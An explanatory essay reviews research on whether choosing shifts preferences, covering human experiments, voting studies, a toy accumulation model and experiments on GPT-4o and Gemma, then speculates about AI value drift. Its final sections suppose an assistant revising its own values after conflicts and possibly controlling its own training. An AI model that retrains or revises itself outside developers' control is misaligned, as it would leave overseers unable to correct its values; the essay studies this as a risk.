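Brain scans don't settle how much of the change happens before the choice. Lee and Daunizeau cite several studies in which brain activity during the choice predicted how much people's ratings later changed, and they take this as evidence that not all the change comes afterwards. But activity during a difficult choice might reflect conflict that people resolve later. Stimulating the frontal cortex after the choice reduces the change, which seems to favour a later process, but Lee and Daunizeau reply that the stimulation may disturb values that people had already revised. Even knowing exactly when the change happens would not show whether people discover their preferences or create them, because refinement and coherence shifts can both happen before the choice.

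### Why better estimates need not lock in an early error

The difference between the two readings matters for path dependence. Suppose Greece is really worth 6.0 to a woman and Thailand 6.3, but her first impression of Greece is 6.9. She then thinks of three more aspects of a holiday there, which suggest values of 5.6, 5.9 and 5.6. If all four impressions are equally reliable, her best estimate is their average:

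(6.9 + 5.6 + 5.9 + 5.6) / 4 = 6.0

Greece starts well ahead but ends up behind Thailand. The order of the four impressions doesn't affect the result, which is their average. Pure refinement therefore tends to remove the influence of a misleading start, as long as she keeps thinking and her later thoughts don't depend on which option is ahead.

A coherence shift violates the second condition. If the early lead for Greece makes her add 0.5 to each of the three later impressions, her estimate is about 6.4 and Greece stays ahead. If the same four impressions had come in the opposite order, Greece would have started behind, and the high impression would have come too late to help it much.

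Stopping early violates the first condition. In Lee and Daunizeau's model, a person who feels confident has little reason to keep thinking, so she may never have the thoughts that would correct a confident but wrong first impression. She can still correct it later if she reconsiders and doesn't treat her earlier choice as another reason to prefer Greece.

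## Do the changes last, build up, and reach political and moral views?

If a woman comes to like Greece slightly more because she once picked it over Thailand, the change hardly matters unless it lasts or grows each time she picks Greece again. Most of the experiments described so far took their final ratings in the same session as the choice, so they can't show whether either happens.

### Holiday ratings three years later

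Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, ran by far the longest follow-up. At University College London, 39 students rated 80 holiday destinations, as in the blind-choice experiment. Nineteen then chose between two destinations at a time, usually two they had rated equally. The other 20 watched a computer choose at random. Everyone rated the destinations again a few minutes later. Two and a half to three years after that, nine students from each group rated them once more.

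After hard choices, ratings of the chosen destinations rose, and they were still higher three years later (p < .025). Ratings of the rejected destinations did not change reliably, and the computer's choices had no effect. Sharot and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.64 straight after the choice and 1.34 at the follow-up. Dividing the average change by its standard deviation gives smaller values, about 1.2 and 0.9. These figures all measure the change against zero, so they include the selection artifact.

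The artifact is a particular problem for follow-up studies because it doesn't fade as long as people's tastes stay the same. A woman who always liked Greece a little more than her first rating suggested will tend to rate it higher both ten minutes and three years later. Without a control, her stable preference would look like a lasting change.

Sharot and colleagues did include a control. About six months after their last ratings, people in the computer group chose for themselves between the same pairs. Their ratings of the destinations they chose had already risen in the first session, but by less than in the group that had chosen early (p < .025).

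Izuma and Murayama raise two objections. The first, mentioned earlier, is that choices made about three years apart may not be equally noisy. The second is that Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups only for the ratings taken in the first session, not for those taken years later.

The drift in tastes behind the first objection could bias the comparison in either direction. If tastes drift over three years, a late choice reveals less about what someone liked in the first session. The control would then underestimate the artifact in that session and overestimate the effect of choosing. But the late choices came only six months after the last ratings, so a new fondness for Greece would show up in both. For the three-year ratings, the control therefore probably overestimates the artifact, and the comparison could miss a real effect.

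The second objection is harder to answer, because only that comparison could show that choosing caused the lasting change. Sharot and colleagues note that the size of the change did not differ reliably between the two sessions, but with nine people this is weak evidence. Judging by their test statistic, the true average rise after three years could be anything from less than a fifth of the measured rise to nearly twice that rise.

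They also found that, even three years later, ratings of chosen and rejected destinations had moved further apart after hard choices than after easy ones. Part of that difference came from the easy pairs, where ratings of the chosen destinations had fallen and ratings of the rejected ones had risen. Regression to the mean would produce these shifts without any effect of choosing.

Even if the change was real, choosing may not be enough to make it last. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people who rate a destination years later may be relying on some memory of their last rating. If so, a change lasts only when people express it in a rating soon after choosing, as everyone in this study did. Researchers could test this by having half the participants skip the immediate ratings.

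### Follow-ups of a week or two

Studies with shorter follow-ups have conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) reports three experiments on odours. In the first two, people liked their chosen odours more both ten minutes and a week after a hard choice, but the artifact could explain this. In the third, described earlier, people decided whether to pay for an odour before smelling it. Those choices could not produce the artifact, and the shift in liking was stable over time. This is better evidence that a change can last, although people may have kept valuing what they had paid for.

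*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), however, reports an experiment in Singapore in which researchers secretly swapped the faces people had chosen. Two weeks later, ratings of the swapped and unswapped faces did not differ, which suggests that any change had faded. The coherence shifts in the job-offer experiments had also mostly disappeared after a week.

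Sharot and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides. Higgins, Rhodewalt and Zanna found that people's attitudes were still changed two weeks after they acted against their views. Lee and Schwarz found that washing one's hands after a choice removed the usual spread, which would make the change very fragile, but their experiment did not control for the artifact.

These studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why some changes lasted. One difference is whether anything happened afterwards to correct them. The holidays were hypothetical, so nobody took the trip they chose and found it disappointing. Sharot and colleagues therefore claim only that the change lasts until people act on their decision.

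### Does experience wear early accidents away?

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people's first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and erratic, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect those preferences. An accidental early choice should therefore have no lasting effect. A man who happens to order sweet wine on his first visit to a bar may order it again for a while, but he will eventually order whatever he likes best.

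Experience can correct a wine drinker's opinion only if he has a preference to discover and tries enough wines to discover it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2006) question the first requirement in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. In three studies, they found that some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If people can't tell whether they are enjoying an experience, it can't correct their opinion of it.

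In *Path dependent preferences* (2006), Hoeffler, Ariely and West question the second requirement. They expected people to start in one region of the available options and stay there if their early experiences were good. Across four studies, people whose first experiences were favourable searched less, tried a narrower range of options, and experimented less as they went on, and their preferences developed less.

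This can happen even if choosing does not change how much anyone likes the options. Suppose the man rates his first sweet wine 7 out of 10 and would rate a dry red on the same list 9. He is happy with the sweet wine, so he keeps ordering it and never tries the red. If he had rated his first glass 3, he would have kept looking. His first choice may be pure chance, but he is more likely to stick with it if he enjoys it.

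Feedback also corrects people's opinions of what they choose more than their opinions of what they reject. Sharot and colleagues cite a study by Vroom and Deci in which business-school graduates valued their chosen job more after choosing it. Experience of the job reduced that increase, but the graduates' lowered opinion of the jobs they had turned down persisted. The study did not control for the artifact, so some of that lower opinion may have been accurate. Still, people rarely get the chance to learn that they were wrong about a job they turned down.

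### Choosing the same option dozens of times

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, studied how repetition affects choice when people get plenty of feedback. They recruited 351 people online for nine versions of a task and reanalysed six earlier datasets.

In most versions, each participant saw four abstract pictures in two fixed pairs and repeatedly picked one picture from a pair. Each picture had its own chance of paying 10 cents. In one version, A and C each paid 70 per cent of the time, while A's partner B paid 50 per cent of the time and C's partner D paid 20 per cent. People chose C more often than A because C was more obviously the better of its pair. After a three-minute break, they chose between A and C for the first time.

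| Version of the task (number of people) | A and B pay | C and D pay | Times each pair appeared | Took C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw what both pictures paid (94) | About 70% and 50% | About 70% and 20% | 30 and 30 | 73% |
| Saw only what their own pick paid (49) | 70% and 50% | 70% and 20% | 30 and 30 | 63% |
| A's pair appeared more often (49) | 70% and 50% | 70% and 40% | 50 and 30 | 29% |
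| C better, but unlucky early on (30) | 60% and 40% | 76% and 56% | 30 and 30 | 50% |
| C better, no early bad luck (29) | 60% and 40% | 76% and 56% | 30 and 30 | 83% |

The third version is the most informative. A's pair appeared more often, so people had chosen A more often, and 71 per cent of them took A (p = .004). Under some earlier theories, people learn how good a picture is compared with its partner, which would again favour C.

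This is good evidence that people's earlier encounters with an option affect their later choices even when the options pay equally well, but weaker evidence that choosing caused the effect. The experimenters presented A more often, so people had also seen it more and knew more about what it paid. To separate these explanations, other people could watch the same pictures and payments without choosing.

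In the last two versions, the researchers varied the outcomes of the early rounds. C was clearly the better picture, but in one version it lost on some early rounds while its partner won. People in that version later chose C less often. After 30 rounds with that pair, they were no more likely to choose C than a picture that paid less. The effect of the early outcomes had lasted despite the feedback, although 30 rounds is not long, and the early losses may simply have lowered people's estimate of what C paid.

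In most versions, participants also estimated how often, or how much, each picture paid. Between pictures of equal value, they gave higher estimates to the ones they had chosen more often (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation has the same weakness as the free-choice paradigm, since someone who mistakenly thinks one picture is better will choose it more often and give it a higher estimate.

Wagner and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each picture has an estimated value Q, learned from payments, and a repetition bias b, which ignores payments. After every choice, the biases change by a fraction η:

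chosen picture: new b = b + η(1 − b)

rejected picture: new b = b − ηb

The person then tends to choose the picture with the higher total of Q and b, and a constant β sets how consistently she does so. This model fitted the choices better than its rivals in 12 of the 15 datasets and came second in the other three. But in the first version in the table, it was the best model for 43 per cent of participants, while a rival in which people learn only the difference between two pictures was the best for 44 per cent.

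*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, found a similar bias among 70 people choosing whole sequences of actions. But neither study shows that an arbitrary choice starts a lasting habit. The Dresden participants chose pictures for the rewards, and the researchers tested them again after a break of only three minutes.

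### When small effects accumulate

*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) discusses how accidental influences might persist over long runs of decisions, a process called self-herding. Whether they persist depends on how much each choice strengthens a preference and how quickly that effect fades. The following model, which does not come from the literature, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

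Let g be the gap between how much a person values two options, A and B. It starts at zero and is positive when she favours A. She takes A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)), where τ is the noise in her choices. With τ = 1, a gap of 1 means that she takes A 73 per cent of the time. Each choice moves the gap by a towards the option she took, and a fraction λ of the gap fades. On average, the gap then changes with each choice by

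expected change = a·tanh(g/2τ) − λg

The function tanh gives the difference between her chance of taking A and her chance of taking B. For small gaps, this difference is close to g/2τ, so the expected change is about (a/2τ − λ)g. A small early gap that arose by accident is therefore expected to grow only if a is larger than 2τλ.

Suppose τ is 1 and a is 0.1. Her first choice, which is arbitrary, raises her chance of making the same choice again from 50 to 52.5 per cent. If λ is 0.1, the gap then shrinks by about 5 per cent per choice on average, and the effect of the first choice fades. If λ is 0.02, the gap grows by about 3 per cent per choice at first and eventually settles near 4.9. At that point she chooses her favourite 99 per cent of the time, even though the two options were equally good.

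With these numbers, the option she chooses first ends up as her favourite only about 60 per cent of the time, because each of the next few dozen choices can still shift the gap towards the other option.

Since λ is the share of the gap that fades per choice, it depends on how often she chooses. If half of any gap fades in a week and she chooses once a day, λ is about 0.09 and accidents disappear. If she chooses five times a day, λ is about 0.02 and they grow. The break-even point is about 14 choices in the time it takes half the gap to fade. An effect that half fades in a week could therefore build up in a habit she repeats several times a day, but not in a decision she makes once a year.

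The repetition biases in the Dresden model follow the same equation when two pictures give equal rewards. The difference between their biases corresponds to g, η replaces both a and λ, and 1/β replaces τ. The condition a > 2τλ then becomes β > 2, however fast the biases change. At β = 3, a person would settle into choosing one of the two pictures about 93 per cent of the time.

The model can also include Plott's hypothesis. Suppose the options differ in value and experience pulls the gap towards the true difference instead of towards zero. With λ at 0.1, she comes to favour the better option whichever one she took first. With λ at 0.02, the worse option can stay ahead if the true difference is less than about 1.8. A difference of 1.8 is large enough that, without any effect of choosing, she would take the better option 86 per cent of the time.

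The model probably overestimates how large the gap would grow in real people, because it assumes that every choice has the same effect. In the snack experiments, easy choices produced no extra spread, and a choice becomes easier as the gap grows. If choices stopped having an effect once the gap reached 1, the gap would stay around 1, leaving her with a mild leaning instead of a fixed habit. The experiments described so far also don't measure a and λ in the same people, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold any real habit is on.

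### Defending a moral or political view one never held

PsyPost reports that Sharot has suggested repeatedly endorsing a political party could entrench a long-term preference for it. Her study tested only preferences for holidays, but other researchers have used the choice-blindness method to study moral and political opinions.

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current moral controversies. A trick survey form then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that it cannot. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 per cent of people missed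 at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

People's original answers were not arbitrary, but the experimenters chose the false ones, so the false answers gave no information about what people believed. However, the experimenters recorded only what people noticed and how they argued on the spot. They did not measure opinions again later, so the results show that people will defend a view they never held but do not show whether they come to hold it.

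In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, and secretly changed some of the participants' answers on political issues to the opposite position. Some participants only had to confirm their supposed answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. In the first experiment, people corrected only about half of the changes. Everyone rated the issues again later in the session and a week later. Both times, opinions in both groups had shifted towards the false answers.

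Regression to the mean would produce some shift towards the false answers in both groups, so it does not explain why the shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. Their own arguments therefore seem to have caused much of the shift, as self-persuasion would predict. But people may have remembered the ratings they gave in the first session, so it is not clear that the shift would have lasted a week without those memories.

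### The first vote

Researchers can't assign people's votes, but they can compare people who turned 18 just before an election with people who turned 18 just after it. The two groups are much alike, except that only the first was old enough to vote.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ebonya Washington (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, compared young Americans' opinions of the president two years after he was elected. Those who had been old enough to vote had opinions two to three times as polarized as those who had been too young. People voted for candidates they liked, but their eligibility depended on their age, not on which candidate they preferred, so the comparison largely avoids the selection artifact.

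Comparing people who were old enough to vote with people who were too young does not isolate the effect of choosing. Eligible voters have more reason to follow the campaign, and parties have more reason to court them, so eligible voters may hold stronger opinions because they know more. They were also about two years older. Mullainathan and Washington found smaller effects when they compared opinions of senators elected in presidential years, when more people vote, with opinions of senators elected in other years.

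Mikael Elinder (2012), in *Correcting Mistakes*, used the voting age in the same way with data from Sweden and the United States, and found no effect of earlier voting on a range of political attitudes. He measured attitudes just before an election, when they best predict how people will vote. Either the earlier result was a fluke, or voting affects opinions for a couple of years and the effect is gone by the next election. Either way, one vote would do little to shape the next. The accumulation model would also predict this, because the effect has several years to fade between national elections.

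In *Does Choice Bring Loyalty?* (2014), Elias Dinas studied attachment to a party instead of opinions of a politician. He used a long-running survey of Americans who had been in their last year of high school in 1965. The voting age in most states was then 21, so some were just old enough to vote in the 1968 presidential election and others just too young. He concluded that voting for a party strengthens people's attachment to it. The next interviews were in 1973, after both groups had been able to vote in the 1972 election, so any remaining difference between them had lasted about five years and persisted through another election.

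The 1968 votes were no more arbitrary than the others. Most of these young people probably leaned towards a party already, and voting seems to have strengthened that leaning. Dinas's evidence therefore supports the idea that acting on a preference can reinforce it for years, but it doesn't show that a vote cast on a whim would create party loyalty. Ballot order could be used to test that, because some places randomly assign the order of candidates' names, and the first name tends to gain a few extra votes. If choosing creates loyalty, people who saw a party's candidate listed first in their first election should on average be slightly more attached to that party years later, though only a very large survey could detect the difference.

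## Do language models shift towards what they have chosen or written?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small chunk at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it continues text well. The parameters stay fixed when someone chats with the model. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The text it can read at once is called its context window.

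If a model praises something and then rates it highly because the praise is still in its context window, the shift in its ratings ends with the conversation, because the next one starts from the same parameters without the praise. A shift caused by further training carries over into every later conversation because the parameters themselves have changed. Some chat products also save notes and add them to later conversations, so a shift that depends on those notes can outlast a conversation, but deleting the notes removes it.

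The experiments that carry the human designs over to language models have measured only shifts that depend on the text the model is reading.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the induced-compliance experiment to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose a side, but that one side would be more useful because they already had more essays for the other.

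The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". It rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers had turned off ChatGPT's memory and the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations for training, so one essay could not influence the ratings given after another.

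Ratings averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the mean after favourable essays and 1.03 below it after hostile ones, and were almost exactly at the mean after essays about statistics. The second study used 900 new conversations, 150 for each combination in the table. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay.

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | Ordered to write the essay | Told it could choose |
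|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an essay about statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the two Putin essays | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The apparent choice widened the gap by about a third, and both halves of the increase were statistically significant. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that the choice would make no difference. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, but stressed that this does not imply consciousness.

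They also describe the effects as far larger than those in human experiments, with a Cohen's d of 2.75 for the favourable essay when the model had a choice. That comparison is misleading, because repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do, so the same shift produces a larger d.

When 39 laboratories repeated the human experiment in its largest test, freedom to refuse made no difference to students' attitudes. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the students in the classic experiments than those in the replication. Its training text probably includes many accounts of the classic result, and it may have reproduced what those accounts lead a reader to expect. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who co-wrote the GPT-4o paper, disputes the replication's conclusion.

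### Was it only the essay in the context window?

A language model that has just written a page praising Putin is more likely to write further praise, whatever its reason for writing the page. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, and three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. But they argue that it cannot explain why choice made the gap larger. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when it could choose, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

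However, the context window contained the instructions as well as the essay, and one instruction was a blunt order while the other was a polite request with a reason attached. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) point out in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that small changes in wording or formatting can greatly alter a model's output. The choice effect could be another example of this. Researchers could test this by writing each instruction in many ways and following every version with the same essays.

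Cummins and colleagues instead reran the first study three times and varied whether the model wrote the essay or the user pasted it in. Ratings followed the essay's slant in both cases, so the model did not need to have written an essay to shift towards it. The same thing happened when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message and labelled who had supposedly written each part.

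This makes the first study poor evidence of anything like dissonance, but it hardly affects the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. Finding a shift in both cases also doesn't show that the two shifts were equally large. Authorship would still matter if the model's own essays moved its ratings further.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance and never claimed it was sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

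An experiment could separate the explanations by deleting the essay before the ratings but keeping the statement that the model had chosen to write it. Any remaining shift would have to come from the record of the choice, since the arguments would be gone.

### Answers labelled as the model's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran a similar test with factual questions. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then repeated the question and invited the model to change its answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on 2,000 questions.

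| Share of first answers changed | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Model's own answer, opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Model's own answer, no advice | 0% | About 12% |
| Answer attributed to another model, all kinds of advice | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The figure of about 12 per cent follows from the averages, since the model almost never changed a hidden answer when the advice agreed with it. It shows how often answers change through random variation and small differences between the prompts. Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

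Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. The last row of the table is the best evidence that the bias depends on whom the answer is attributed to. A second opinion from a similar model is useful evidence, because that model is presumably right about as often. Gemma's own earlier answer adds no information that Gemma could not work out again. A careful reasoner would therefore give more weight to the other model's answer, but Gemma stuck to the visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

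The type of text may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that an essay shifts ratings whoever wrote it. An essay is full of arguments and slanted language, which can affect what comes next under any label. The letter "a" or "b" contains no argument, so the label can matter more.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. A more modest explanation is that people in the training text usually stand by what they have just said, so the model is likely to repeat an answer labelled as its own. Their experiments test two other explanations but do not distinguish between these.

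The model might have given more weight to anything in the prompt than to facts stored in its parameters. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was there. The model still changed its initial answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2 per cent of the time) than when it could not (33.2 per cent).

The other possibility was that the model was copying its earlier answer. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. This resembles a choice-blindness experiment, except that the false answer was plainly wrong. The model changed 74.5 per cent of these false answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its real ones, so it did not copy whatever answer it was shown. But it may copy more often when it is unsure, as it would be about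 many latitudes.

Despite this bias, the model still changed its answer 39 per cent of the time when it received opposing advice with its first answer on display. When that answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, another OpenAI model, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But Kumaran and colleagues measured answers to factual questions, such as a city's latitude, and confidence in those answers, so their results don't show that models come to value what they have chosen. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on reducing choice-supportive biases.

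### Simulated students and household products

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) followed Brehm's design more closely. In the study, Gemma 2, an older Google model, played characters with invented life histories. Each character rated three household products from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home, and rated all three again.

Some characters ran on the model with little added to it. For others, the model worked through a series of prompts based on a psychological theory before each action. The prompts based on Festinger's theory had the model look for inconsistencies among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, then pick a way to remove them. They also stated that people typically rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it.

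With these prompts, the chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 points after a hard choice and 0.15 after an easy one. Without them, the rises were 0.20 and 0.02, neither clearly different from zero with 50 simulations of each kind. Prompts based on self-perception theory also produced a large rise after hard choices, so the results do not favour one theory over another.

The researchers also kept adjusting the scenes until the human pattern appeared. For example, some characters became suspicious of the manufacturers, so the researchers gave characters a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study. Matyas and colleagues say the results show that their mechanisms are sufficient to produce the effect. The results are not evidence that the model tends to justify its choices unprompted.

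The comparison with people is also doubtful. Matyas and colleagues describe their figures as changes in the chosen item's rating, but compare them with Brehm's figures for spread, 0.86 and 0.47. In his study, the chosen item's rating rose by only 0.20 and 0.33. If their description is right, the characters without theory-based prompts came closest to his students after a hard choice.

In Matyas and colleagues' version of the one-dollar study, characters who agreed to call a dull task enjoyable later rated it 1.15 if they had received $5 and 1.33 if they had received $200, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those asked only to say how they had found it rated it 0.40. This suggests that attitudes shifted, although Matyas and colleagues say that these characters showed no attitude change in any experiment. The smaller payment did not produce the expected larger shift. As in the Putin experiments, a positive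 description already in the text may have been enough to raise the later rating.

The simulations also show how a shift could last without any change to the model's parameters. When a character resolved an inconsistency, the program saved the resolution as a written note for the model to read later. The new attitude existed only in these notes, but it could influence later scenes.

### The tests that are missing

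None of these studies used a rate-rate-choose control. This matters little for the Putin experiments, because the researchers decided which essay the model would write. It matters more for the product simulations, where the characters chose freely after the first rating and before the second, so the selection artifact could account for some of the rise. The hidden answers in the latitude experiment come closest to such a control, because they show how much answers vary when the model cannot see what it chose. Experimenters cannot hide people's own choices from them as completely.

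None of the studies tested an arbitrary choice between two options the model valued about equally, either. This would be easier to test with models than with people, because an experimenter can write the choice into the conversation. For example, she could ask a model to rate Greece and Thailand, then pick one by coin toss and insert a line in which the model chooses it. If the model's ratings then moved towards that country, and moved less when the line attributed the choice to another model, the cause would be attributing the choice to the model, not an existing preference.

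No known study repeats the essay or latitude experiments on a model released in 2026, although one may exist. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, tested several models for what they call cognitive dissonance, but they used structured prompts that revealed self-contradictions and did not ask the models to make choices or write essays.

Related work suggests that the effects found in older models may be weaker in newer ones. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that the order of the evidence still affected judgments of guilt in GPT-5.2, but much less than in GPT-4o. In *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, models often preferred to keep an incoherent identity their instructions had given them, even when offered a coherent one. This preference was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

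To test for change that lasts beyond a conversation, researchers could train one copy of a model on conversations in which it picks Greece, and another on the same conversations with Thailand as the pick. They would then ask both copies to rate the two countries in a new conversation that mentions no earlier choice. A difference between the copies' ratings would have to come from their parameters. The researchers could also ask about things the training conversations never mentioned, such as how much the model values beaches or cool weather, to see whether the training had changed more than the answer to one familiar question.

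## Would an AI's first resolutions of its value conflicts become lasting goals?

An AI assistant that tries to be both candid and kind will sometimes have to give up some of one for the other. For example, a man who has paid to print 200 copies of his dull memoir asks the assistant whether the book is any good. The assistant gives candour 5.1 points and kindness 5.0, so it tells him the book is dull. If he had worded the question slightly differently, kindness might have scored higher.

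Because of this decision, the assistant revises itself to add 0.5 points to candour whenever candour conflicts with kindness. A woman then asks whether she could have saved her mother by noticing the symptoms sooner, and the honest answer is probably yes. With its original values, the assistant would have scored kindness at 5.5 and candour at 5.2, and dwelt on how hard the symptoms were to spot. After the revision, candour scores 5.7, so the assistant gives the honest answer. If it had chosen kindness in the memoir case and added the 0.5 points to kindness instead, it would have chosen kindness again in the woman's case, by 6.0 to 5.2.

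Chance variation in a conversation about a memoir would therefore lead two copies of the same assistant to answer her differently. Each copy might then revise itself further in the direction it had already taken. This could happen even if the assistant feels nothing, because valuing candour here means giving it weight when deciding what to say.

### What a lasting difference requires

The memoir verdict can cause lasting path dependence only if it could have gone either way, it changes what the assistant consults in later conflicts, and nothing restores the original considerations.

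A verdict can go either way because of noise, which more thought would reduce, or because nothing determines the right answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. He points out that she might end up with very different values depending on which books she read first, even if she eventually read them all. He also doubts that she could settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake just by knowing every fact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the related problem that some human values may not be comparable on a common scale.

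This makes value conflicts harder than the choice between Greece and Thailand, where further thought could correct a misleading first impression. If nothing determines how much kindness to give up for candour, further thought has no right answer to converge on.

Resolving one conflict can change the values an AI applies to later ones. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, an assistant might come to treat candour and kindness as ways of helping people make good decisions, or as ways of making people feel respected. The memoir case could influence which of these it settles on, and it would then apply that broader value to cases unrelated to books. Ngo suggests that training could also build a model's reasoning about such a trade-off into its parameters. He expects a tension between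 simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values and goals.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a procedure for combining conflicting values, although the values are a person's rather than an AI's. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that an AI would infer someone's preferences and combine them into a utility function, which ranks outcomes on a single scale. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the method starts with the most abstract preferences, such as preferences about which preferences to have, and works down, updating its procedure after each level so that early steps affect later ones by design.

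However, Armstrong's method has some protection against accidents. It works from the preferences a person holds at about one time, so the AI could run the procedure again on the same preferences. It also adds up weighted preferences instead of choosing one, which leaves room for compromise. For example, the assistant could have told the man that two chapters were good and the rest needed work.

If the assistant decides each new case from its original values, even an arbitrary verdict on the memoir has no effect on the answer the woman gets.

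### What the human mechanisms would need in a machine

Festinger's account requires an unpleasant state that the system acts to end. A machine without one could still have a training objective that rewards consistency. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links self-improvement in language models to reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments of cases until they agree. It associates this process with greater accuracy and truthfulness. That is encouraging for factual questions, but an assistant could build a coherent set of values around either candour or kindness. If it scored itself on coherence, it would have a reason to adjust its other values to fit the memoir verdict, whichever way that had gone. The human studies of discomfort are only an analogy here, because they don't show how strongly such an objective would affect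 an assistant's values.

Self-perception requires a record of past choices that the system uses as evidence of its values. The human research is more informative about this mechanism, because a machine with such a record could draw the same inference as a person. In the blind-choice experiment, people's ratings did not change when they knew a computer had chosen, so it may matter whether the choices in the record are labelled as the system's own. The language model that stuck to answers labelled as its own is some direct evidence that this label can matter.

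If the record keeps only the verdict, a later version of the assistant could also overestimate how clearly one value won. Suppose candour's lead over kindness follows a bell curve across cases, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A later version that knows only that candour won the memoir case should estimate its lead there at about 0.8 points, but the actual lead was 0.1. Recording the scores as well as the verdict would prevent this error.

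Value refinement requires uncertain estimates that further thought can change. A coherence shift also requires the emerging decision to influence those estimates. A language model that reasons in writing reads its own earlier sentences, so an early remark in favour of candour could make later considerations seem to favour candour too. Experiments on models would be needed to show whether this happens.

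The human results suggest that a system should avoid saving its values right after a decision. The shifts in the job-offer experiments had mostly faded a week later. If a system recorded its values before such a shift faded and trained on them, it could make the shift permanent. It could avoid this by reassessing its values in a new conversation that does not mention the decision.

Repetition can have an effect as long as each of a series of similar decisions leaves a trace. An assistant may face the same conflict thousands of times a day, but the effect depends on how often those decisions are used to revise it. The rate at which human preferences fade over days or weeks can't be used to estimate the rate for a machine, because its parameters don't change merely with time.

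### Self-training, copies and editing

A developer could collect a thousand of an assistant's past verdicts and train it to reproduce them, and the assistant could do the same if it controlled its own training. People can't train themselves on their past decisions this directly. No known study has repeatedly trained a model on its own verdicts in value conflicts to see whether an arbitrary first verdict survives, but some recent experiments are similar enough to be useful.

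*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances models took on topics such as immigration during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, strongly affected those stances. Later training on preferences between answers changed them little. One Llama 3 model scored 0.38 for neutral answers on immigration after fine-tuning on one dataset and 0.01 after fine-tuning on another. These results suggest that a model's early verdicts on value conflicts could have a lasting influence if developers used them as fine-tuning examples, although the study did not train models on their own verdicts.

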